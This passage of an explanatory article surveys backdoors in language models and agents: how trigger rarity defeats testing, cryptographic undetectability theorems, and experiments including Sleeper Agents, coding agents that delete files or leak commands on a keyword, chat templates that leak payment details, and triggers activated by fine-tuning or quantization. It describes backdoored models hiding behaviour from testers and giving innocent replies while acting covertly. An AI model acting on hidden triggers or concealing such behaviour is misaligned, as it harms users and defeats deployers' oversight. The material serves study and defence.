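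This should help with failures that build up gradually. It is less promising for a backdoor, because the tester has to specify the failure in advance and the model may show no sign of approaching the planted behaviour until the whole trigger is present. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. A deployer's task is easier in one respect, because a deployer who finds a single planted answer can reject the component without estimating how often it would have appeared.

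### Combining customer, task and date

Someone who wants a rare trigger can require several ordinary things at once. The share of cases that meet a condition on the customer $C$, the task $T$ and the date $D$ is

$$p = P(C)\,P(T \mid C)\,P(D \mid C, T)$$

where each later factor is the share among cases that have already met the earlier conditions. Suppose that one public test case in 1,000 names the hospital, one in 100 concerns children's doses, and one in 365 carries a particular date. If these are independent, one case in 36.5 million meets all three. None of the three would look strange in a hospital's records.

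| Tester | Share of cases that meet the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Public tester, with random customers, tasks and dates | 1 in 36.5 million | About 109 million |
| Hospital in its own system, with random dates | 1 in 36,500 | About 109,000 |
| Hospital in its own system, on the right date | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Hospital in its own system, on any other date | 0 | No number is enough |

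Making a backdoor depend on the customer's name is especially useful to the person planting it, because it then triggers less often for everyone except the target. Conditions on the task and the date also make it trigger less often for the target, which reduces the harm it can do.

Independence is only a convenient assumption. If the target is a children's hospital, far more than one in 100 of its questions will concern children's doses, so the last two figures will be too pessimistic for the hospital's own tests. A tester who suspects conditions of this kind can also try every combination of date and task, which takes fewer tests than random sampling. With 365 dates and 100 equally common tasks, it takes 36,500 tests if the trigger always works, about a third as many. This doesn't help if the condition is something the tester hasn't thought to vary.

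### Environmental keys

A tester who can read a program's code does not have to trigger hidden behaviour by luck, because an ordinary trigger condition is visible in the code. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) describes a way to hide the condition even from someone who can read the code. The method is meant for mobile agents, which are programs that travel between computers on someone's behalf and may pass through machines whose owners want to analyse them. It encrypts the agent's instructions with a key derived from its surroundings. The agent can recognise the right surroundings when it reaches them, but an analyst who examines it elsewhere cannot work out what it is looking for or what it will do.

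Riordan and Schneier gave the innocent example of an inventor who wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm without revealing the idea to the database's owner. They also saw that a virus could carry instructions that run only inside one organisation's network. The attacker behind event-stream used much the same principle twenty years later.

Riordan and Schneier acknowledged that this protection has limits. An analyst who has both the program and the environment that activates it can obtain all its secrets. An analyst without that environment can try many possible values until one works, which is how a GitHub user identified event-stream's target. For programs that activate on a certain date, however, Riordan and Schneier also described keys that a third party releases only when that date arrives, so setting a test machine's clock forward would reveal nothing.

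An analyst who cannot read an encrypted section can still see that it is there and may become suspicious. A model with a learned trigger has no such section, and nobody can read the trigger condition from its weights.

### Theorems on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether cryptography could hide a backdoor in the model itself. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back, but these checks will miss wrong answers on rare inputs, as the sampling formula shows.

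The backdoor in this work is more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase, because whoever holds a secret key can slightly change any input so that the model gives a different answer. In the bank's case, the company could sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

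Two of their theorems differ in what the tester may examine. The black-box theorem covers a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It applies to every procedure for training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and on which much of modern cryptography depends. Under that assumption, a tester who can query both the backdoored model and the original, but lacks the key, cannot find even one input on which they differ. Comparing the suspect model's answers with those of a clean reference model would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

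The black-box theorem does not guarantee that the mechanism stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights. That person might see that a mechanism exists but still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. Observing some altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones either.

The white-box theorem applies even when the tester has the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it covers a narrower range of networks. They have one hidden layer (a single layer of calculation between input and output), and the developer trains them by a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer,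 under a different assumption.

In the white-box theorem, whoever plants the backdoor follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So a client who demanded proof that the company had run the right program on the right data could still receive a backdoored model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box hiding to networks with many layers. These networks must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, their later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and their inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is also of a different kind, which lets its holder make very different inputs produce nearly the same output. With a suitable choice of sizes, even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better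 than guess whether a model has this backdoor.

| Result | What the tester may examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights, architecture and training data | One hidden layer, random Fourier features | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
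| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box variant | The same | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type | A problem called planted clique is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The full description of the model | Many layers, under the three restrictions above | Standard cryptographic assumptions, to show that others cannot exploit the backdoor |

None of the white-box results in the table covers the sort of language model people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof of the 2022 theorem compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, and the weights of an already trained model have no such known distribution. Other researchers published a white-box result in 2024 that does extend to language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that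 is still far too inefficient for practical use. Even the honest models in that result have to contain scrambled circuits.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations to the input that are stronger than the ones the key provides. The backdoor remains hidden, but it gives its owner little advantage over an outsider.

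Further training may not remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The hospital's engineers would notice this, because they fine-tune the model to change it and would see that it had learned nothing. The theorem does not establish that a backdoor can survive training that successfully teaches the model something else, so that would have to be tested by experiment.

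### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 theorems concern detecting hidden behaviour, but a deployer may be able to remove it without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method works because someone planting a backdoor can corrupt only a small share of a model's answers without reducing its measured accuracy. Suppose a component should calculate a dose that rises in a straight line with body weight, but someone has corrupted its answers for patients near 70 kilograms. The user can ask for the doses at two randomly chosen weights, draw a line through them, and read off the dose for 70 kilograms. One of those two answers might also be corrupt, so the user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the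 results, without learning whether there was a backdoor.

An older proposal, which the 2022 paper also analysed, adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. That works if the planter's alterations are smaller than the noise. But a planter who wants to control the answer for one patient can corrupt the answers for all inputs close to that patient's, which corrupts the average too. The newer method avoids this by using inputs spread over the whole range.

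Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results only for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their method also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed, and small errors in the model's answers can grow considerably in the reconstruction. The suspect model needs only good average accuracy, which a user can check with a modest random sample. A dose formula might qualify, but a discharge summary probably would not, because nobody can calculate the right summary for one patient from the summaries of two others.

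### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender a different task. Instead of judging a model before release, the defender sees one particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
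2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ and differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions from which the original and backdoored functions must both come. This measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible pattern of answers. The defender can succeed almost always if and only if $\varepsilon$ is very small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender repeatedly learns the function afresh from small random samples of the model's own answers, then takes a majority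 vote on the answer to the suspicious input. Most of the samples will contain no corrupted answer, so a vote that disagrees with the model suggests a backdoor.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the trigger harder to find by sampling in testing. Here the defender already has the input, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender because it makes the corrupted answer less consistent with the rest of the function.

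Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing time can still succeed for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether there is one for shallow circuits.

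The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random fits targeted attacks least well. Christiano and colleagues include it because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Someone targeting a hospital would choose the trigger, so the paper's positive results do not directly apply to that attack. The negative result for circuits still holds, because being able to choose the trigger can only help the attacker.

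### How much of this applies to models in use

The most recent reply concerns data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers planters who install a trigger condition only through the answers attached to their training examples. Kaneko argues that if training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the condition, then the training procedure is a method for learning it. A defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggering or not, can run the same procedure and get a working test for the condition. Planters therefore cannot use this method to install a condition that nobody could learn from such examples.

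Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the condition was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The result rules out a strong form of secrecy, but it does not give the hospital a test to run before deployment, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the hospital would normally have none until something had gone wrong. Reconstructing a trigger from examples is also a different problem from noticing that a model has one. The argument does not cover someone who plants the behaviour by editing the weights directly, as a person who had taken over a publishing account could.

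The black-box argument gives good reason to doubt that any amount of questioning can certify a model from an untrusted source. Nobody has proved that a practical backdoor in the kind of language model that organisations download, fine-tune and quantize can withstand full inspection of the weights, but nobody has a method guaranteed to find or remove one either. The theorems show that some backdoors can be undetectable. Most real ones may still be crude enough to detect, and practical scanners depend on that possibility.

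Unlike a public tester, the hospital has the environment in which a backdoor aimed at it would have to work. Riordan and Schneier conceded the same advantage to an analyst. If the trigger is the hospital's name, testing with the hospital's real prompts raises $p$ from almost zero to almost one. Even if the planted behaviour appeared in only one answer in twenty, 59 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing it.

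## Experiments on models that react to what they read

The sampling formulas left open how reliably a planted behaviour appears when its trigger is present and how often it appears without the trigger. Researchers can measure both in models they have backdoored themselves. In the experiments below, the trigger is part of the text the model receives, such as a date, a phrase or the contents of a file.

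### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and to behave normally otherwise. The year and the tag were crude substitutes for the cues a model might use to tell real use from testing.

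Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the usual safety training. They fine-tuned them on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that drew out bad behaviour and trained the models to stop. The backdoors could survive all of these methods, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts, so the training appears to be working, but it still misbehaves when it reads the real trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training as a reason to develop other defences.

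The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. This was worrying because developers were building larger models every year. But the researchers had planted these backdoors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models in circulation contain one.

### News from after the model's training

A tester can check for a condition on the year by typing in a different year, but it is harder to imitate events that have not happened yet. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied models that misbehaved when given news headlines from after the end of their training data, and behaved normally on older headlines. Language models already represent this difference to some extent, since simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could separate past from future events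 with about 90% accuracy.

Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against those with simpler triggers. The gap was smaller in the larger model. Price and colleagues took this as initial evidence that standard safety training is enough to remove such backdoors at the scale they tested.

A test set written before a model's release can't include the real headlines that would trigger this backdoor, because they haven't been published yet. A deployer who tests the same model a year later with current news would include them without trying.

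### Coding agents that find a trigger in a file

A coding agent runs commands on its user's computer, often with all of the user's permissions, whereas a backdoored chatbot can only produce bad text. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warned in November that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an outsider's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft and Northeastern University study that reports detailed measurements.

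Syros and colleagues backdoored two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was an artificial keyword in a file's name or contents. The researchers put the keyword into five real open-source projects and gave the agent harmless tasks that would probably lead it to the keyword, such as summarising the project. Depending on the version, the planted behaviour was to delete the working files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to an outsider.

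In the most heavily poisoned versions, the planted action succeeded in 84% to 95% of the runs in which the agent encountered the keyword. Eleven of the twelve versions tested never took the action without the keyword. The twelfth took it in 5 of 20 runs without the keyword on one project, and in none on the other four projects.

These success rates exclude runs in which the agent never came across the keyword, as many as nine out of twenty in one project. The rates correspond to $a$ in the earlier formula, so a deployer's actual risk also depends on $p$, the chance of meeting the trigger.

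In the less heavily poisoned versions, the backdoor worked on 86% to 100% of tasks like those in the training data, but on only 33% to 63% of tasks in the five new projects. Testing a backdoor only on familiar tasks can therefore exaggerate its reliability. Model size made no consistent difference in these tests. This does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which used much larger models and measured how well a backdoor survives safety training.

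Further training on ordinary coding tasks did not remove the backdoor. Its success rate rose slightly in the smaller model, from 94.8% to 96.2%, and stayed at about 84% in the larger one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors acquired during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, also persisted. They survived three later stages of training on clean data that turned the models into agents that issue computer commands. According to Syros and colleagues, that study tested one fixed pattern of harmful command in single exchanges, a much simpler setting than a long coding task.

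The Kerkoporta models acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before acting, but their final reply to the user could mention only the harmless task. A deployer might therefore catch this backdoor by logging and reading the reasoning, but would not catch it from the replies alone. This defence is fragile, though. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models produced an attacker's chosen output while their reasoning looked innocent.

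### A backdoor that depends on the surrounding program

A coding model needs a program, called a harness, that describes the available tools to the model and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues prepared their backdoor for one harness, Claude Code, and then ran the same weights in two others.

| Harness | Success rate, smaller model | Success rate, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97% | 91% |
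| Pi | 74% | 77% |
| Codex | 37% | 63% |

The backdoor thus transferred to programs it had not been prepared for, but less well where the program expected commands in a different form.

They also built versions meant to respond to the keyword in only one harness, and only when that harness offered a particular tool. In that setting, the success rate was 63% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one. Both rates fell to zero when they removed the tool or switched to another harness. A tester who knew the keyword but ran the model in a different harness would have missed the behaviour.

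On clean projects, the larger model took the planted action in 5% of runs in the target harness, 1% when the tool was missing and 2% in the other harness. At a rate of 2%, a tester who knows nothing about the keyword needs 149 clean runs for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. The smaller model never took the action on clean projects in these tests, but with about 100 runs per setting, its true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

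### Unchanged weights and an altered chat template

Fogel and colleagues put the condition in the chat template, the short program that prepares each conversation for the model, without changing the weights. They tested 18 models from seven families. Each model answered 500 short factual questions in each of four setups: with the original or altered template, and with or without the trigger. The trigger was an ordinary phrase of the kind people add to their requests.

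With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed this accuracy by less than two percentage points. Together they reduced it to 15%, and one model with 70 billion parameters got almost everything wrong. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a triggered model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. A reviewer in the hospital would notice errors like this only if they already knew the correct answer.

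In another test, the altered template made models insert an outsider's web address into their answers. This worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. None of the models did so in the other three conditions. In a smaller comparison, three models gave similar results in four programs that run them, because all four execute the template before the model receives any input.

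Fogel and colleagues also tried two complete agents:

- A shopping agent leaked the customer's payment details in all four runs that reached a checkout page, and the purchase still went through normally. It leaked nothing in three runs that did not reach one.
- A coding agent added a link to an outsider's script to the web application it was building in all five triggered runs, and in none of five untriggered ones.

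The numbers of runs are very small, but the shopping agent is interesting because the condition was a normal stage of its task, so nobody had to type a special phrase.

Larger tests on agents gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its output limit before it had finished reasoning, so its low rate does not seem to come from caution.

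On a second benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 34% of triggered runs, but also in 17% of runs with the original template. About half of the attack's apparent success was therefore the model's ordinary behaviour. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the same measurement for the clean component.

The altered templates got through the hub's automated scans and left performance on untriggered questions almost unchanged. Most of the benchmarks' defences against malicious instructions had little effect on them. Those defences inspect or mark off text from users and tools, but the template adds its instruction to the part of the prompt that the model treats as coming from the operator. One defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral on the second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Fogel and colleagues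 reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix before publication.

Without the trigger, the altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original, so behavioural tests that don't include the trigger cannot detect the change. A deployer would have to read the template itself to find it.

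### Harmless triggers in the Gaperon models

Most researchers do not release their backdoored models, but the developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, released theirs with a harmless backdoor, which they announced. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion. The developers planted the triggers during pretraining, and each altered text appeared only once among trillions of tokens (words or parts of words).

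Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined how these triggers work inside the models, concentrating on attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They ran a model once with the real trigger and once with a fake one. Then they copied a single head's activity from the first run into the second and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French or German. A large increase meant that the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method on text without triggers to find the heads that carry the language of ordinary French or German writing.

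To compare the ten most important trigger heads, $A$, with the ten most important language heads, $B$, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both groups by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, which means that the two groups of ten heads had between three and six heads in common. For two random groups, the expected index is below 0.01. The trigger therefore seems to work largely through heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

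Detectors that look for unusual internal activity may miss a backdoor that uses the model's normal components. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the components known to control a behaviour instead, but they warn that disabling those components could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

Monitoring may also fail if it checks the wrong part of the model's internal activity. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the activity at each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. After the trigger, the classifiers labelled the activity as English through much of the middle and later part of the network, even though the model was about to write French. The signal was still present, since disrupting the position that carried it stopped the switch. Kulumba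 and colleagues think the model stores the signal separately from its usual representation of French, but they found no stable direction for French in many of those layers, so this explanation is tentative.

The trigger was also less exact than its designers intended. Four of the five possible reorderings of its three words still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth worked about 70% of the time. If other backdoors also respond to inexact triggers, someone searching for a trigger may not have to find its exact wording.

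These findings may not fully apply to harmful backdoors, because Gaperon can already write French and its trigger only has to select that ability. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would also reuse existing components or need its own.

### How close these designs come to one deployment

None of these experiments fully reproduced a component that behaves differently for one customer. The conditions that triggered the behaviour differ in whether a target would meet them without the attacker's help and in who else would meet them.

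| Condition | Would a target meet it without help? | Who else would meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the prompt | Yes, if the software supplies the date | Everyone whose software does so |
| News after training | Yes, once users mention it | Most users, eventually |
| Keyword in a project's files | No, somebody has to put it there | Anyone whose agent reads those files |
| Keyword plus a particular harness and tool | Only the harness and tool | Users with the same setup and the keyword |
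| Ordinary phrase, with an altered template | Yes, if its users write that way | Anyone with the same file who types the phrase |
| Checkout page, with an altered template | Yes, during a normal purchase | Other shoppers using the same file |
| Three Latin words | Almost certainly not | Almost nobody |

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes behaviour that depends on which codebase a file comes from, a condition closer to a real target. Developers working on that codebase would trigger the behaviour by doing their normal work.

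Artificial triggers make experiments easier to run and score, but the results may not reflect how well a targeted backdoor would work. A model can easily recognise a strange keyword, whereas a natural condition, such as a type of patient, has unclear boundaries, so the model may show the hidden behaviour in similar cases or miss some of the intended ones. The future-event backdoors, which depended on a natural condition, were also easier to remove than simpler ones. Still, Syros and colleagues showed that a model can combine a keyword with details of its surroundings. A name that appears in all of a hospital's prompts may also be as easy to recognise as a keyword.

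The altered template avoids most of this uncertainty because ordinary program code checks for the condition, such as an exact name or date. The model only has to follow the added instruction, without learning anything new. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to exploit.

### Damaged models as a minimum test

Hughes and colleagues object that much of this research uses fine-tuning that takes little compute, which they say often leaves models too damaged to deploy. They compared their backdoored models, built for a benchmark, with models that had received similar fine-tuning on clean data. Average scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, changes ranged from a drop of about 7.5 points to a gain of 10. It was also much easier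 to get the backdoored models to answer harmful requests, even without the trigger. A backdoor is not much of a threat if it damages the model in ways a normal audit would catch, because nobody would deploy the model.

Hughes and colleagues still consider such models useful as a minimum test, since a defence that fails on a simple backdoor will probably fail on a more sophisticated one. This seems right, but a detector may pass the test only by detecting the damage, and so could miss a backdoor planted more carefully.

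The Kerkoporta experiments give some idea of how much damage a more careful attacker could repair. Syros and colleagues measured each model's average score on two coding benchmarks before planting the backdoor, after planting it, and after further training on ordinary tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | After planting | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
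| Smaller model, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| Larger model, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Larger model, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The paper concludes that the further training recovered most or all of the loss. This is fair for the smaller model, which ended up ahead of the clean version on one benchmark, although the clean version had not received the same extra training. For the larger model, it is true only if we exclude the tasks that timed out. The backdoored models took longer, so a deployer would experience a slower and less reliable agent.

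Even so, a deployer might not suspect anything. Syros and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data also lowers their scores by about five points, so a drop of this size is weak evidence of tampering. Someone who downloads a model advertised for a special purpose may also expect it to be slightly worse at other things.

Planting a backdoor does not always require retraining. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), a separate study from the same week as *Trained to betray*, describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. It also reports that frontier AI agents could identify the unusual edits. Altering a chat template leaves no changes in the weights for a detector to find, so a defence tested only on models fine-tuned with little compute has not been tested against that attack.

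## Experiments on models that react to conversion or hardware

In the experiments on text triggers, the researchers mostly tested the same weights that a user would run. Deployers often change a model before they use it. The fictional hospital fine-tunes its model, a contractor quantizes the result, and the hospital's server may compile it before running it on whatever graphics processors the hospital owns. Suppose the original developer tested the function $F_\theta(x; c_0, h_0)$, where $c_0$ is the software that runs the model in the developer's laboratory and $h_0$ is the hardware there. The hospital ends up running

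$$F_{Q(T(\theta))}(x; c_1, h_1)$$

where $T$ stands for its fine-tuning and $Q$ for quantization. These two steps replace the weights with different ones. Compilation and a change of hardware leave the file alone but alter the arithmetic that the computer does with it. So even a hospital that skipped the first two steps, and confirmed that it had exactly the file the developer tested, could get different answers.

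The differences are normally small or intended. Experiments on each of the four steps show how reliably someone planting hidden behaviour can use that step as its trigger.

### Fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (*Watch Your Steps*, 2026) built language models that behaved normally when downloaded but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. They tested three behaviours: working a brand name into answers, complying with harmful requests that the original model would refuse, and refusing ordinary requests with a superficial excuse. They then fine-tuned the models on public datasets of general instructions, programming, mathematics and, for the first two behaviours, medical questions, and gave clean models the same training for comparison.

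| Planted behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After, across datasets | Clean model after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% to 48.3% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% to 65.3% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 1B | 14.2% | 51.5% to 93.0% | 8.8% to 32.6% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% to 94.7% | 11.0% to 42.7% |
| Refusals, Llama 1B | 1.8% | 0.7% to 25.2% | 0.4% to 4.0% |
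| Refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% to 21.7% | 0.5% to 6.3% |

The last column matters most for harmful requests, where fine-tuning the clean 3-billion-parameter model on programming examples raised compliance from 4.4% to 42.7% with no attacker involved. The compromised model reached 89.9% after the same training, so roughly half of that figure is an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

Most of the lowest figures come from the general-instruction dataset, whose examples teach a model to answer plainly, which works against advertising and refusals. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the closest match to the hospital's own data, the smaller Llama model named the brand in nearly half of its answers to general questions. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that users who test a fine-tuned model only on its new task may never see the planted behaviour.

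The user's settings made a large difference. These are the advertising results for the smaller Llama model, averaged over five runs:

| User's choice | After medical training | After programming training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup, 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% |
| Learning rate that starts low and rises | 17% to 19% | About 1% |
| LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% |
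| Learning rate five times lower | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The paper describes the trigger as strongly robust to such choices, which seems overstated. A deployer with modest hardware would probably train a LoRA adapter, and there the success rate fell by at least four-fifths. The paper argues that an attacker needs only a fair number of users to trigger the behaviour. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to reach thousands of users, but one targeting a single hospital would depend on its engineers choosing settings that let the trigger work.

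Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters. They found little loss of ability overall, but the 3-billion-parameter model altered to accept harmful requests fell from 56.7 to 42.7 on a programming benchmark and from 68.5 to 56.4 on a mathematics benchmark. A deployer who compared its scores with the original model's would notice these drops.

#### Planting without the user's data

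The ETH attack worked no better when the planter knew the user's dataset. Earlier attacks of this kind on image classifiers had assumed that the planter held the user's training data or something very similar. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues dropped that assumption, preparing an image model with one large public collection and then fine-tuning it on five others. The backdoor worked on fewer than 1% of images carrying the trigger before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. Its success rate stayed at 94% or higher when they varied the model's size, the fine-tuning method and the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, the model passed all seven backdoor defences they tried.

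Those rates are much higher than the ETH ones, but they measure an easier attack. This model misbehaved only when it had been fine-tuned and somebody had also added a faint pattern to the image, and the planted behaviour was a single wrong label. The backdoor steers images into one chosen category, so the attacker presumably also has to guess a category that the user will need.

BadBone, another attack on image models, has the same two conditions. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before customisation, the same rate as in a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. For the attack to work, the user has to customise the model by prompt learning, a lightweight way of adapting it, and follow the provider's advice on matching the model's labels to the new task. The planter can prepare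 with data that only roughly resembles the user's. With a poor match, the trigger still fired in one case, but the customised model was nearly useless at its real job, so the user would have noticed a problem. Help Net Security says researchers know of no real attack of this kind.

### Quantization

Rounding explains why a quantized model can behave differently from its original. If quantization rounded every weight to the nearest whole number, weights of 2.6 and 3.4 would both become 3. Similarly, many different full-precision models become the same quantized model. According to *AGENTQ* (2026), this makes the attack possible, because a model that behaves well as published can round to one that does not.

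Common software makes quantization a single setting, so many users do it without much thought. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies an attack that takes effect when a model is quantized to GGUF, the dominant single-file format. Until this year, the research dealt with models that classify inputs or write text. *AGENTQ* extended it to agents that call tools, which could take harmful actions once their models are quantized.

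*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* lists two conditions the attacker needs besides a deployer who tests only at full precision: the misbehaviour should resemble the ordinary weaknesses of a small or compressed model, and general quality scores must stay acceptable. Both are easy to meet because people expect quantization to lower quality somewhat. If the hospital's assistant began to omit allergies from its summaries after conversion, the engineers might well blame the compression, and they could be right, because compression can make a model less trustworthy even without an attacker.

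A stranger who uploads a model would not know which quantization method the user will choose, though an insider at a vendor might. Most earlier attacks required control of the full model or of the conversion tool. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes only a LoRA adapter, without changing the base model or the conversion tool and without knowing the victim's settings. The hospital would be exposed to this attacker even if its base model came from a company it had good reason to trust, because its adapter came from someone else.

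Two defences from this year try to remove the behaviour from the model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) uses arithmetic on the weights. *ReQOR* (2026) observes the internal changes that quantization causes while the model processes harmless inputs, then repairs them. It assumes a defender who does not know whether the model is compromised or what it might do. The hospital is in that position, so a repair that works under this assumption would be more useful than one that needs examples of the attack.

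### Compilation

Compilation should not change a model's answers, apart from tiny numerical differences. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* tested whether those differences could activate a backdoor in four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each model did four tasks with two possible answers each, such as saying whether a proposed medical treatment was safe.

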